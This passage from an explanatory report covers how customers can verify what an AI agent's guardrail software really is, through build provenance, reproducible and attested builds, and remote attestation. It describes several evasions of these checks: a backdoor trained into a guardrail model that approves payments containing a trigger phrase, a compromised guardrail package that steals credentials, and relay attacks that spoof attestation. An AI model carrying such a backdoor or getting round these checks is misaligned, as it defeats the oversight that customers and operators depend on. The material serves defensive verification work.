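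The advisory confirms the compromise but doesn't name a campaign. Google's open-source security team makes the link to TanStack in OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), attributing the package to the same worm, known as "Mini Shai-Hulud". Two network addresses in that entry also appear in the TanStack advisory. This overlap is consistent with Google's attribution, but it would be weak evidence by itself because the addresses belong to a public messaging service.

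The attacker seems to have got in by a different route. The security company Gurucul, citing the project's own report, says that someone stole an employee's GitHub access token and used it to start workflows across the organisation's repositories. Isolating builds from one another does little against an intruder who can start them as an employee. If the intruder can also change the source, even a level 3 builder will produce an accurate record of a malicious build. Requiring two-person review would help more, as long as the stolen token doesn't let its holder turn the requirement off.

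A company that installed Guardrails AI 0.10.1 could have truthfully told its customers that the software was checking its agent's output. The advisories describe credential theft and don't mention weakened filters, so tests of the guardrail might well have come out normal while the program was stealing keys from its server. Customers who care about a safeguard's origin have to worry about a compromised release as well as a dishonest developer.

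The same thing can happen through a dependency. Suppose G uses guardrails-ai as a component, and the travel company built G 3.2 that evening. G's own record could still be perfect, because a file's SLSA level doesn't depend on the levels of its dependencies. The record might also omit some dependencies, since completeness is only a best effort up to level 3.

Checking every component separately is a lot of work. Cesarano and Monperrus examined a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects and found that they declared 4,664 direct dependencies, which brought in 11,508 packages altogether. According to SLSA, few organisations can check every record in such a chain. It suggests that a trusted party do the checking and publish one signed summary, but the customer must then trust that party too.

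Evidence on how widely organisations use provenance is thin and mostly qualitative. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private meeting of ten practitioners from eight organisations. Many were still unsure how to interpret SLSA's levels, and they described difficulty verifying large volumes of records and establishing which job had run a build. They also complained that they couldn't always tell what software was on GitHub's hosted machines or how often GitHub updated it. The group was too small to represent the industry, but its members work on the problem, so ordinary customers are unlikely to be doing better.

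### Signed models and AI bills of materials

If G is partly a language model, like Llama Guard, its behaviour depends mostly on a file of weights. A developer can hash and sign that file like any other. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes also attaching in-toto statements, signed through Sigstore, to the hash of the weights. One set would cover the training datasets, code, software environment and settings such as random seeds. Another would cover the release, including the file format, any code that comes with the model, and malware scan results. A gate in the customer's system would then admit, quarantine or block the model. The work is a short position paper with a plan for testing the gate but no results yet.

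Signing the file does address a real danger. Cesarano and Monperrus note that in February 2024 researchers found roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face with malicious code that ran when someone loaded them. A customer who checks the signature will at least notice if an intruder has replaced the developer's file.

But a signature only identifies the weights the developer released. Suppose someone trained a backdoor into G's model, so that it approves any payment whose description includes an odd phrase. The backdoor would be stored in the same numbers as everything else the model learned, and every customer would receive the same file with the same hash and a valid signature. Tan and colleagues accept that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, and that scanning the file can't reliably find a subtle one.

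The training record is also harder to check than a build record. A verifier can try to rebuild an ordinary program from source and compare the files. That doesn't work for a model, because repeating a training run generally gives slightly different weights. A signed list of training data is still only the developer's statement, though the developer can't later deny making it.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of an AI system's components. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends CycloneDX, a common format for such lists, with fields for the model's hash, the source of its training data, the hash of the software package it runs in, and settings such as its numerical precision. The precision setting could reveal that a company had quantized a model without changing its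 name.

They tried the system on a cancer-prediction model in a simulated secure research environment and reported 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity". That model used XGBoost, a technique based on decision trees, so the result is little evidence of how the system would perform on agents built on large language models. They also cite a finding that existing tools often generate different lists for the same software, which makes the lists less reliable as inventories. The accuracy of a list also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the tool. If the travel company generates G's bill of materials on its own server, a customer who doubts the company has little reason to believe the entry for numerical precision.

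### What the travel company can now show

Suppose an independent host builds G 3.2 at level 3 from the public repository, two people approve each change, and the travel company publishes the record. A verifier who trusts the host can be fairly confident that the file with hash 9f2c… came from source code that anyone can read. The record supports the claim of origin, and checking it would have caught the private advertising code in any of the versions that bypassed the public source.

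A programmer who installs a package from npm has the file and can hash it, but the travel company's customers never receive G, so they can't. The record for version 3.2 would remain valid even if the servers were still running version 3.1, because it describes a build that took place. Customers know which hash to look for, but they still need a way to learn the hash of what the server has loaded.

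## Reproducible builds: checking a program against its source

Provenance for G 3.2 is only as trustworthy as the host that signed it. A reproducible build removes the need to trust that host, because anyone who has the source can build G again and compare the hashes. By the usual definition, given in *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the specified files bit for bit. The program's authors decide what counts as the same environment. The travel company might require one version of the compiler (the program that turns source code into a file computers can run) but allow any clock setting or folder name.

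A build can be repeatable without being reproducible. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) note in *Attestable Builds* that services like GitHub Actions make builds easy to repeat. But if the company ran its workflow twice, it might well get two copies of G that behave alike but have different hashes. An outsider who rebuilt G and got a third hash couldn't tell from the hash whether a harmless date or the private advertising code caused the difference.

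Building a program in the same environment doesn't guarantee identical files. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) gives the example of Nix, a package manager that supplies the same source, libraries and compiler on every machine. The output can still vary if the compiler or a build script behaves differently from one run to the next.

### Two rebuilders, two hashes

Levsen's list of common causes of unreproducible builds includes "timestamps" six times, followed by build paths and "all the rest". Many compilers write the date into the finished file, and some record the build folder. Archiving tools may store files in whatever order the disk returns them. A build that uses the newest version of a library can also produce a different result after a new version is released.

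Suppose a university and a consumer group both rebuild G 3.2 from commit 7ad1…. The official file, which GitHub's machine built on 2 November, has the hash 9f2c…. The university's build on 9 November has the hash 41d7…, and the consumer group's build on 12 November has the hash c08e….

The rebuilders then compare the files themselves with diffoscope, which unpacks files and locates the differences. It finds the build date in G's start-up message and the name of the build folder in its error messages. Both rebuilders set their clocks to 2 November, use the folder name from GitHub's machine and build G again. The university now gets 9f2c…, but the consumer group gets 70f5….

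The remaining difference is in a library that reads itineraries. G's build instructions specify "version 2.1 or later". The university had downloaded 2.1.4, the version listed in G's build record, but the library's maintainers released 2.2.0 before the consumer group started, so the group installed that instead. When the group installs 2.1.4, it also gets 9f2c….

The date and the folder name were harmless, but a new library version could have changed which payments G blocks. The company can prevent all three differences by taking the date from the commit, leaving folder names out of the file, and adding a lockfile that lists the exact version and hash of every library.

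Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice, reported in May that the Debian package condor gave inconsistent results because the build recorded the version of the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. With the search tool grep, one rebuilder got a match and another didn't, because the build downloaded translations from a remote site and the result depended on when it ran.

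### Debian's rule

Debian, a Linux operating system that volunteers maintain, has pursued reproducible builds longer and at a larger scale than almost any other project. Its first mass rebuild, in September 2013, reproduced 24% of packages, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026).

Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* that, since 9 May 2026, Debian has blocked new packages from entering "testing", the branch that will become the next release, if its rebuilder can't reproduce them. Debian also blocks updates to existing packages that used to reproduce and no longer do. Gevers added in a follow-up that maintainers can ask for an exception if they explain why they can't fix the problem. According to Levsen's slides, packages already in testing that never reproduced can stay for now, so the headline of It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian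 Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* slightly overstates the change. The article reports that among packages that are the same for every type of processor, 23,731 passed and 414 failed.

Reproduction rates vary enormously between kinds of software:

| Packages | Identical after a rebuild | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, packages common to all processors | 98.3% | Levsen |
| Debian's next release, packages for standard PC and server processors | 97.2% | Levsen |
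| Debian's current stable release, same processors | 95.6% | Levsen |
| Security updates to the stable release, same processors | 82.7% | Levsen |
| Nix, more than 80,000 packages | Over 90% | Reproducible Builds, February 2026 |
| 12,180 popular Python releases | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the rebuilding tool | Reproducible Builds, July 2026 |
| Docker images that could be built, from a sample of 2,000 GitHub repositories | 2.7% without configuration changes | Reproducible Builds, February 2026 |

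The Debian rates in the table come from attempts to recreate the files Debian distributes, using a record of the original build environment. Debian also runs a stress test that varies the build conditions. In that test, Reproducible Builds counted 36,485 packages of the next release, or 95.4%, as reproducible on standard processors. Gevers acknowledges that some people call recreating the distributed files the "easy" test, but argues that it matters more to users. He is right for the purpose of catching an attack, because comparing two rebuilds with each other cannot show whether the machine that made the official copy was compromised.

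The low rates for Python and Docker make agents harder to check, because Python is the default language for working with AI and companies often deploy agents as Docker images, which bundle a program with the software it needs. Cannon (2026) writes in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that Python packaging has no defined way of making builds reproducible, though he thinks this could be done without extra effort from package publishers.

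Most failures probably don't conceal an attack. In July 2026, Reproducible Builds summarised a Python study by Dietrich and colleagues, who wrote a tool that ignores differences it can show to be unimportant. Among rebuilds that started from equivalent source, it accepted 60.2% of those made by one rebuilding tool and 78.9% of those made by another. But a verifier who accepts such a match has to trust the tool's rules about which differences are unimportant, which isn't necessary when the files are identical.

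Docker images are harder to reproduce. In a study of 2,000 repositories, which Reproducible Builds described in February, only 56% produced an image. After the study's author changed the build configuration, 78.7% of the images that could be built still failed to reproduce.

Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, tests whether each app is reproducible when it publishes it. The July report describes how Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had once passed. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those builds gave identical files, so about 78% of the versions were still reproducible. Missing dependencies caused most of the failed builds. If a customer may need to investigate G 3.2 in two years, somebody should keep copies of its libraries and compiler now.

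Someone also has to rebuild the program and compare the result with the distributed file. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that reproducible builds improve security only when independent parties keep checking the distributed files. Levsen, who helps run Debian's rebuilder, asks others to set up their own: "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a bad file, because anyone who doubts the reported mismatch can repeat the build. But a customer who only reads one rebuilder's results still has to trust that rebuilder.

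### Backdoors that survive a rebuild

Rebuilding works best against code that enters between the source and the finished file, as it did at SolarWinds and TanStack.

Reproducible builds don't help when the malicious code is in the source. If the travel company's public repository contains a rule that approves every payment to one airline, all the rebuilders will include the rule and get the same hash. Their agreement proves that the rule is in G, but this is useful only if someone reads the source and notices the rule.

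XZ Utils, a compression package for Linux, was a subtler case because its source existed in two versions. Like many older projects, it published releases as archives containing the repository's code plus some build scripts that a maintainer had generated separately. In 2024, researchers discovered that an attacker had added a malicious script, build-to-host.m4, to the archive. The script was part of an attack that could compromise servers running OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to a machine remotely. People who read the code in the public repository could not have found the script because it wasn't there. But packagers built from the archive, and a rebuilder using the same archive could have produced the same backdoored program and reported a match.

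To close this gap, a verifier needs to build from the repository or compare the archive with it. The comparison can be laborious. Li and colleagues, in another paper from the July report, studied 2,984 Python packages and found that version labels seemed to identify the right commit for 85% of them. For the rest, auditors would have had to search more than 10.3 million commits. Matching file contents instead reduced the search to fewer than 65,000. The safest course for G is to build from commit 7ad1… itself and ignore any source archive the company packed separately.

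### Thompson's compiler

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson described a backdoor that doesn't appear in any source code. To attack G this way, someone first modifies a compiler so that it recognises G's source and leaves out the payment check. Reading G's source wouldn't reveal the change, but reading the compiler's source would. The attacker therefore also makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both modifications when it compiles it. After compiling this version once, the attacker deletes the malicious lines from the source, but the backdoor still passes to each new compiler built with the existing one. If everyone who rebuilds G uses that compiler, they will get matching files without a payment check.

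David Wheeler proposed a test called diverse double-compiling. To check a suspect compiler, A, the verifier compiles A's public source with an unrelated compiler, B, to produce a new compiler, C. C's bytes will probably differ from A's even if A is untampered, because B generates code differently. But C should behave identically to an untampered A, since both implement the same source. The verifier then uses C to compile A's source again. If A was built from that source by an untampered copy of itself, the result must match A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's tricks, the result won't match, because C never received them.

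The test requires a compiler with deterministic output, and it fails if B contains the same backdoor. Hugenroth and colleagues object that it doesn't settle where to get a trustworthy B or where to run the test safely. Bootstrapping addresses the first question by building a modern system from as little ready-made software as possible. According to Reproducible Builds' February report, Laurent Huberdeau wrote pnut, a C compiler that can build itself from human-readable source using any standard command shell. It can then build TCC, a small C compiler. Many independent shells exist, so a verifier can repeat the process with several, and an attacker would have to put the same backdoor in every one.

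This attack is unlikely against a travel agent's guardrail, because an attacker who wants to weaken G would find it much easier to compromise one of its libraries. But the compiler is part of the root of trust for every rebuild, so rebuilders who all download the same copy of it are less independent than they look.

### Attested builds

Some builds can't be made reproducible. Hugenroth and colleagues give the example of phone firmware that contains a signed component. Common signature methods need a fresh random number for each signature, and making that number predictable can expose the private key. Outsiders can't rebuild closed-source software at all.

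An attested build produces signed evidence of how a program was built, so a verifier doesn't have to build it again. The build takes place in an enclave, a hardware-isolated area that the machine's owner is supposed to be unable to alter. In a Cambridge-led prototype by Hugenroth and colleagues, each build starts a fresh enclave from a public disk image, which the platform measures. The enclave fetches the source, and a small recording program stores the source's hash before any of the project's own code runs. The build then runs in a sandbox, a restricted area inside the enclave. When it finishes, the recording program takes the output file's hash, and the platform signs a statement containing the enclave's measurement and both hashes, which goes into a transparency log. Checking the signature and the hashes takes a verifier almost no time.

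The prototype added about 42 seconds of start-up time. Building eleven programs one after another took 1 hour 34 minutes, 14% longer than on an ordinary server. With a more secure sandbox, it took 2 hours 14 minutes, 62% longer than on the ordinary server. The programs included the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that nobody had yet managed to make reproducible. None of the eleven needed changes to its source code. Developers usually need to change fewer than ten lines of a GitHub workflow, which is far less work than removing every source of variation from a program and its dependencies.

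Kettle is a similar system from Confidential.ai, where Arko and Asad work. It hashes the source, libraries and build tools, combines the hashes in a tree like a transparency log's, and puts the root in a standard SLSA record. It then puts the hash of that record in a field of a report that an AMD or Intel processor produces and signs. The processor's signature therefore covers the build record, and the build machine holds no separate signing key that an intruder could copy. The person requesting the build also supplies a random number that must appear in the report, so the host can't pass off an old report as a new one.

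A verifier still needs a reference value for the enclave, which is the measurement a genuine copy of Kettle should have. The company publishes this value, and because Kettle's disk image is reproducible, anyone can rebuild it and calculate the measurement independently. The prototype's designers also recommend making the first image with a reproducible build. With attested builds, developers can therefore make one image reproducible instead of thousands of programs.

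The two teams disagree about how much protection the recording program needs. Kettle doesn't yet have an inner sandbox. Arko and Asad plan to add one but say the chain of evidence holds without the planned extra layers. Hugenroth and colleagues consider a sandbox necessary because remote attestation covers what the enclave loaded when it started, not what happens inside it later. Build scripts can run any code, so a malicious script that gained control of the enclave could, in principle, alter the recording program in memory and request a signature on a false record, and the measurement would still look right. Hugenroth and colleagues have the better argument when the developer is under suspicion, since the developer writes the build scripts.

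### What each method leaves to trust

| | Signed provenance | Reproducible build | Attested build |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier trusts | The build host and its staff | One honest rebuilder, or the verifier's own machine | The maker of the enclave hardware, and the recording program |
| The verifier has to | Check a signature and a policy | Rebuild, or consult rebuilders | Check a signature and a reference value |
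| Main work for the developer | Setting up a hosted build | Removing variation from the program and its dependencies | Small changes to the build setup |
| An attack that still works | Corrupting the host | Putting a backdoor in a compiler that all rebuilders use | Breaking the enclave |

None of the three protects against malicious source. A reproducible build requires the least trust in any particular company but takes the most work. With an attested build, whom the verifier must trust depends partly on the hardware. The Cambridge-led prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so the verifier relies on Amazon for both the cloud and the signature. Kettle relies on AMD or Intel instead. Arko and Asad exclude invasive physical attacks by whoever houses the machine from their threat model, so a developer that wants to convince sceptics should build on someone else's hardware.

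Developers can combine the methods. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running a reproducible build in enclaves from several chipmakers. If the resulting files match, a verifier needs only one of those chipmakers to be trustworthy and doesn't have to know which. Ron and Monperrus, whose work appears in Reproducible Builds' February report, want to remove the need to trust any chipmaker. They run the compiler in a virtual machine that produces a mathematical proof that a specific compiler built a specific file from specific source code.

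### What a developer with secret source can offer

If the travel company kept G's source private, it could still let an auditor read the source and rebuild G. The auditor would also need the compiler and build tools, which licences sometimes prevent a company from sharing. The auditor's report should give the hash of the finished file. Hugenroth and colleagues observe that audit reports usually name only the commit, so a customer can't connect the audit to the program the company shipped.

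An attested build connects a program to its source without a rebuild. The company would publish a signed statement that commit 7ad1… produced file 9f2c…, and the auditor would publish a signed statement about commit 7ad1…. The public could check that both statements refer to the same commit, but would have to trust the auditor about what the commit contains.

The source can stay hidden from the build host too. Under Kettle's confidential option, the company checks the enclave's measurement and then sends the source through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Because Kettle arranges its inputs in a hash tree, the company could also prove that one library was part of the build without listing the others. For example, it could show customers that G contains guardrails-ai 0.10.0 and not the compromised 0.10.1, but they would learn nothing about the libraries it left out of the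 proof.

### Which parts of an agent can be rebuilt

A verifier can rebuild guardrail programs and the software that connects a model to its tools if the developer does the work to make those builds reproducible. System prompts, tool permissions and configuration settings are mostly text and don't need to be built, so a verifier can hash them directly. If the developer packs them into the same image as the guardrail, one hash covers them all. A verifier can't check services that other companies run unless those companies publish their own evidence.

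Retraining a model doesn't normally reproduce its weights, which makes them the exception among the files a developer makes itself. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what a second run would have to match: the training code, the data, settings such as the learning rate, the random numbers actually drawn, the software tools and the hardware. Hatta argues that even complete disclosure of a model's components does not guarantee that someone else will get identical weights.

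Part of the reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the computer starts from the left, and 0.6 if it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of small units, and the order in which it combines their results can change from run to run. Training then uses each slightly different result to calculate the next update. After many updates, the two models may perform equally well, but their weights will have unrelated hashes.

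Exact retraining is possible in some cases. Hatta cites work by Chen and colleagues, who reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model exactly by recording and replaying the random choices made in training and patching other sources of variation. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, can also repeat a run on the same platform and software version with the right settings, though its developers don't generally promise identical results on different hardware. For a large language model, the main obstacle is cost, since a verifier would have to pay to repeat the whole training run. The verifier would also need the training data, which developers often can't legally share.

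If G includes a language model, the practical solution is to treat the finished weights as an input to the build, like a library, and record their hash in the lockfile. Rebuilders can then confirm that G contains those exact weights, but they still have to rely on the developer's account of the training.

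## Remote attestation: what a server has loaded

A customer who has rebuilt guardrail G 3.2 knows that the official file has the hash 9f2c…, but not whether the travel company's servers are running that file. The customer can't rely on a server's own report of the hash, because whoever controls an ordinary server can make it report any hash. In remote attestation, the report comes from a part of the machine that the operator is not supposed to control.

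That part is usually the processor, though Amazon's cloud uses Amazon's own system. It isolates an enclave's memory and processing from every other process on the same machine, according to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. The host's operating system and hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) stay outside the enclave. Early enclaves held one small program, but many now hold a whole virtual machine, so a developer can put most of an agent system inside an enclave.

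### From start-up to the first request

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, distinguishes three roles in remote attestation. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values and the manufacturer's certificates. The relying party acts on the result, for example by sending or withholding data. A program on a customer's laptop can be both verifier and relying party.

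Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, set out the steps for Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on private data. Other systems differ in detail, but the core is similar:

1. The enclave starts. As the platform loads the image, it hashes it and stores the result, the measurement, where software in the enclave can't overwrite it.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
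3. Software in the enclave creates a key pair, keeps the private key, and hashes the public key together with the nonce.
4. The platform puts this hash in a report with the measurement and the firmware version, and signs the report.
5. The verifier checks the certificate chain, the firmware version, the measurement, and the hash of the key and nonce.
6. If everything matches, the verifier uses the enclave's key to set up encryption and sends its data.

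Leaving out some minor fields, the signature is

`Sign_P( m ‖ f ‖ SHA3-512(K ‖ n) )`

where P is the platform's private signing key, m is the measurement, f is the firmware version and security settings, K is the enclave's public key, and n is the nonce. The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

Without n, a server could keep presenting an old report. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) found this gap in WhatsApp's AI service. Without K, the operator could show a genuine report and then read the customer's data on an unprotected machine. Without f, a customer might trust a processor with a known flaw, or an enclave in debug mode, which lets the host read the enclave's memory.

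### Checking the travel agent

Suppose the travel company puts G 3.2, its settings, the system prompt and the software that calls the airlines into one image, and runs the image in an enclave on an AMD processor. A consumer group rebuilds the image from public source and calculates that its measurement should be b7e0…. This differs from 9f2c…, the hash of G's file, because the image also contains an operating system and everything else the agent needs.

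A customer's program sends the nonce 5c19… and receives a report.

| Check | What the program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | The signature leads back to AMD's root key | Pass |
| Firmware and settings | The version is current and debugging is off | Pass |
| Freshness and key | The hash matches one computed from 5c19… and the server's key | Pass |
| Measurement | The reference value is b7e0…, but the report contains 2d44… | Fail |

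The program doesn't send the booking because the server has loaded the wrong software, even though the processor is genuine and the report is new. The measurement alone can't show what is wrong, but the consumer group kept the measurements of earlier releases, and 2d44… belongs to version 3.1. Once the company installs 3.2, the program sends a new nonce, gets a report containing b7e0…, and sends the booking.

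The program that checks the report must also work correctly. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists a flaw that Cocos AI disclosed in August. On AMD machines, Cocos AI's software could accept a report whose key and nonce field was empty. Such a report has a valid signature but isn't tied to the customer's request. Cocos AI rated the flaw critical, at 9.1 out of 10.

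### Who measures and who signs

Four widely used platforms produce this kind of evidence.

| Platform | What it measures | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The enclave's image, with separate hashes for parts such as the kernel and the application | Amazon's Nitro system, under Amazon's certificates |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine's starting contents, plus registers that record later stages of start-up | A small Intel enclave on the same machine, under Intel's certificates |
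| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine's starting contents | A security processor inside the chip, under AMD's certificates |
| NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode | The GPU's firmware, driver and security state | The GPU, with a key built into it, under NVIDIA's certificates |

Amazon signs Nitro's evidence itself, so it doesn't help a customer who distrusts Amazon, whereas Intel and AMD sign evidence for machines in other companies' data centres. AMD's usual signing key depends on secrets in the chip and on the firmware version, which makes it hard to present a processor with old firmware as an updated one.

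NVIDIA's evidence shows that a GPU is genuine and in its protected mode, but it doesn't identify the model or the guardrail. To identify those, a verifier has to combine NVIDIA's evidence with evidence from the processor. In *Remote Attestation*, Cohere, an AI company that hosts models for businesses, describes its commercial service for doing this. On AMD machines, a program at the customer's site sends a nonce and checks the processor's evidence itself, then consults an NVIDIA service about the GPU. On Intel machines, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, which the customer's program verifies.

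The Intel arrangement is simpler for the customer, but it relies on Intel both to make the processor and to judge the evidence. Intel offers proof that its service ran unmodified code, but that proof comes from Intel enclaves. In both arrangements the program at the customer's site is Cohere's, so a customer who suspects Cohere should inspect that program too.

### Models that need several GPUs

At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte. NVIDIA introduced its confidential mode with the H100, which typically holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need 13 of them. The evidence then has to cover every GPU, and something has to protect the data passing between them.

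NVIDIA supports a mode on servers with eight H100s in which one protected virtual machine controls all eight GPUs and the switches that link them. Traffic on those links is unencrypted, so customers have to trust that nobody is tapping them. The later Blackwell generation encrypts the links, and eight of its B200 chips have about 1.4 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the trillion-parameter model. For the Rubin generation, NVIDIA has announced protection across a rack of 72 GPUs.

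Large models can therefore run in protected hardware, but "confidential GPU" is too vague for a customer to rely on. The customer needs to know which GPU generation the developer uses and whether the evidence lists every GPU that holds part of the model. Cohere says each replica in a deployment, meaning each copy that shares the workload, must pass the same checks. But checking each copy doesn't show how the hardware protects a model split among several chips.

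### What a measurement can show about G

The customer's program could reject 2d44… only because the consumer group had worked out b7e0…, the correct value. Without it, the report would have proved only that a genuine processor had loaded something with the fingerprint 2d44…, and a fingerprint doesn't show whether the software blocks payments. A verifier without a reference value can tell that the measurement has changed, but not what changed or whether the original software was any good.

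Getting the reference value from the developer isn't enough either. If the travel company published b7e0… without source code, a match would show only that the server had loaded the image the company intended. The measurement becomes evidence about G only when a reproducible or attested build connects b7e0… to source code that people can read. Cohere publishes its expected measurements in signed releases and says that its image is open source and reproducible. It argues that customers therefore don't have to take its word for what is running, which is true of customers who rebuild the image or trust someone else who has.

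The measurement can also miss software that starts later. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains this problem for Kubernetes, a system that starts and stops containers (packaged programs) on many machines. Confidential AI, the company behind Kettle, measures the virtual machine when it starts, before anyone knows which containers it will run. The measurement distinguishes machines that load different software at launch, but not different containers started later on the same machine. If G were one of those containers, replacing version 3.2 with 3.1 would leave the measurement at b7e0….

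The usual remedy is a rule in the measured image that allows only containers with listed hashes to start. Cohere measures such a container policy. The rule should also cover start-up options, since someone could launch the right version of G with its payment check switched off. Such rules are difficult to write without gaps. In August 2026, Edgeless Systems, which makes the Contrast tool for running containers in enclaves, disclosed that the policies Contrast generated did not detect every substituted image. Model weights need similar treatment because they are often too large to include in the starting image. The image can contain their hash and load only a file that matches it.

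A fresh report can also contain an old measurement. The launch measurement dates from when the virtual machine started, perhaps weeks before the report, and wouldn't reveal a later attack on G. Cohere nonetheless writes that its repeated checks reflect the environment's "current state".

### Which server is at the other end

All of these checks can succeed while the customer is connected to a different machine. Most internet connections use TLS (Transport Layer Security) for encryption. Before any data flows, the two sides exchange messages, called the handshake, to agree on a shared secret. The server normally also presents a certificate that ties its key to a name, such as the travel company's web address. Attested TLS adds a remote attestation report to this process, often inside the handshake.

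*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two designs, one from Intel and one proposed at the IETF, in which the server sends the attestation report instead of the usual certificate. The client learns what software the server loaded but not whose server it is, so an attacker who controls the network can divert the connection to any enclave that runs the same software.

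G's image is public, so an attacker could run it on another AMD machine and obtain a valid report containing b7e0…. An intact enclave on that machine would still keep the attacker from reading the booking. But if the attacker had broken into the enclave, perhaps by extracting its keys, every customer's connection would be at risk, however well the travel company protected its own servers.

In a relay attack, the subject of CVE-2026-33697 (an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws), a machine in the middle presents a genuine enclave's report as its own. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical description of a protocol, and found that none of the methods prevented relay attacks. Four methods used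 a single value: TLS's own nonce, a separate nonce for remote attestation, the server's public key, or a number that both sides compute from the client's opening message. The other three combined these values.

Suppose the travel company is dishonest. It keeps one proper server running G 3.2 but serves customers from an ordinary machine with no guardrail. If the report covers only a nonce, the ordinary machine can forward the customer's nonce to the proper server, collect a fresh report and pass it to the customer's program, which accepts it. If the report also covers K, the ordinary machine needs the matching private key to complete the handshake, and that key is supposed to stay in the enclave.

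Cocos AI and Contrast both combined a nonce with the server's key, so attackers needed to obtain a private key. Miladinovic and colleagues, replying for Cocos AI, accept the finding but maintain that the protocol is secure as long as the key never leaves the enclave. They concede that it shouldn't depend on that one assumption. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 and classes the attack as local and highly complex.

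That defence is reasonable against an outside attacker. Ordinary TLS also fails when a server's private key leaks, and Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection. The defence is much weaker when the developer is the suspect. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet point out that some systems supply the key to the enclave from outside while it is running, so the supplier could keep a copy. Keys can also be guessable if they are made from poor random numbers. A later draft by Sardar and colleagues cites a flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors, which could return such numbers while reporting success. Anyone reading G's source should therefore check that the enclave creates its own key from good random numbers and cannot export it.

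### Tying the report to the connection

The order of events in TLS makes this hard to fix within the handshake. The key that encrypts the customer's data depends on a hash of the handshake messages, one of which contains the report. The report can't include that key, because the key can't be computed until the report is finished. Sardar's group proposed a stronger method that ties the report to an earlier key, used only for handshake messages, but it still doesn't tie the report to the key that encrypts the customer's data.

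The alternative is to produce the report after the handshake. In the design that Usama and Tiru (2026) presented to the IETF (Usama is Sardar, so the leading critic is also promoting a replacement), the signature covers

`Sign_P( device state ‖ Hash(K ‖ E) )`

where E is a value that both ends derive from the secrets of their TLS connection. Suppose the dishonest company tries its relay again. The customer's connection to the ordinary machine gives E = 61af…, while the ordinary machine's connection to the proper server gives E = d302…. The proper server signs a report covering d302…, the customer's program expects 61af…, and the check fails. The company could succeed only by getting the enclave to sign a value from somebody else's connection, which is another thing to look for in the source.

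A client that gets the report only after the handshake must not send anything sensitive before then. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a client-side gate. The gate lets the opening message through, then holds back everything else, including the last step of the handshake, until the client has verified that the server's contribution to the shared secret came from the enclave.

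Binding a report to its connection does not prevent diversion, because an attacker's own copy of G can produce a properly bound report. The client also has to establish whose machine it has reached, for instance by checking an ordinary certificate. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the evidence prove which organisation the machine belongs to, on the theory that diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack. This helps a customer who trusts the organisation avoid impostors, but it doesn't help much if the customer is checking the organisation itself.

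### How vendors and the IETF have responded

Cocos AI published its advisory in March 2026, with no complete workaround. It planned to adopt the stronger handshake method first and then explore reports after the handshake. Privasys, another vendor, switched to reports after the handshake in September, the day after publishing several advisories. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its demonstration code in July, and one of the affected IETF proposals was withdrawn by its authors the next day.

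Two cases are disputed or unresolved. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) reproduces a security record stating that older versions of Contrast accepted a valid report from any machine. The record implies that version 1.16.0 fixes the problem, but Sardar and colleagues still call Contrast vulnerable in their September draft. Accepting reports only from known machines would help, but they ask how customers would get a trustworthy list of chip identifiers. Meta's service for WhatsApp originally relied on TLS's own nonce. Sardar and colleagues say that Meta's updated specification adds the server's key but is still vulnerable. Their draft predates the October revision of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025).

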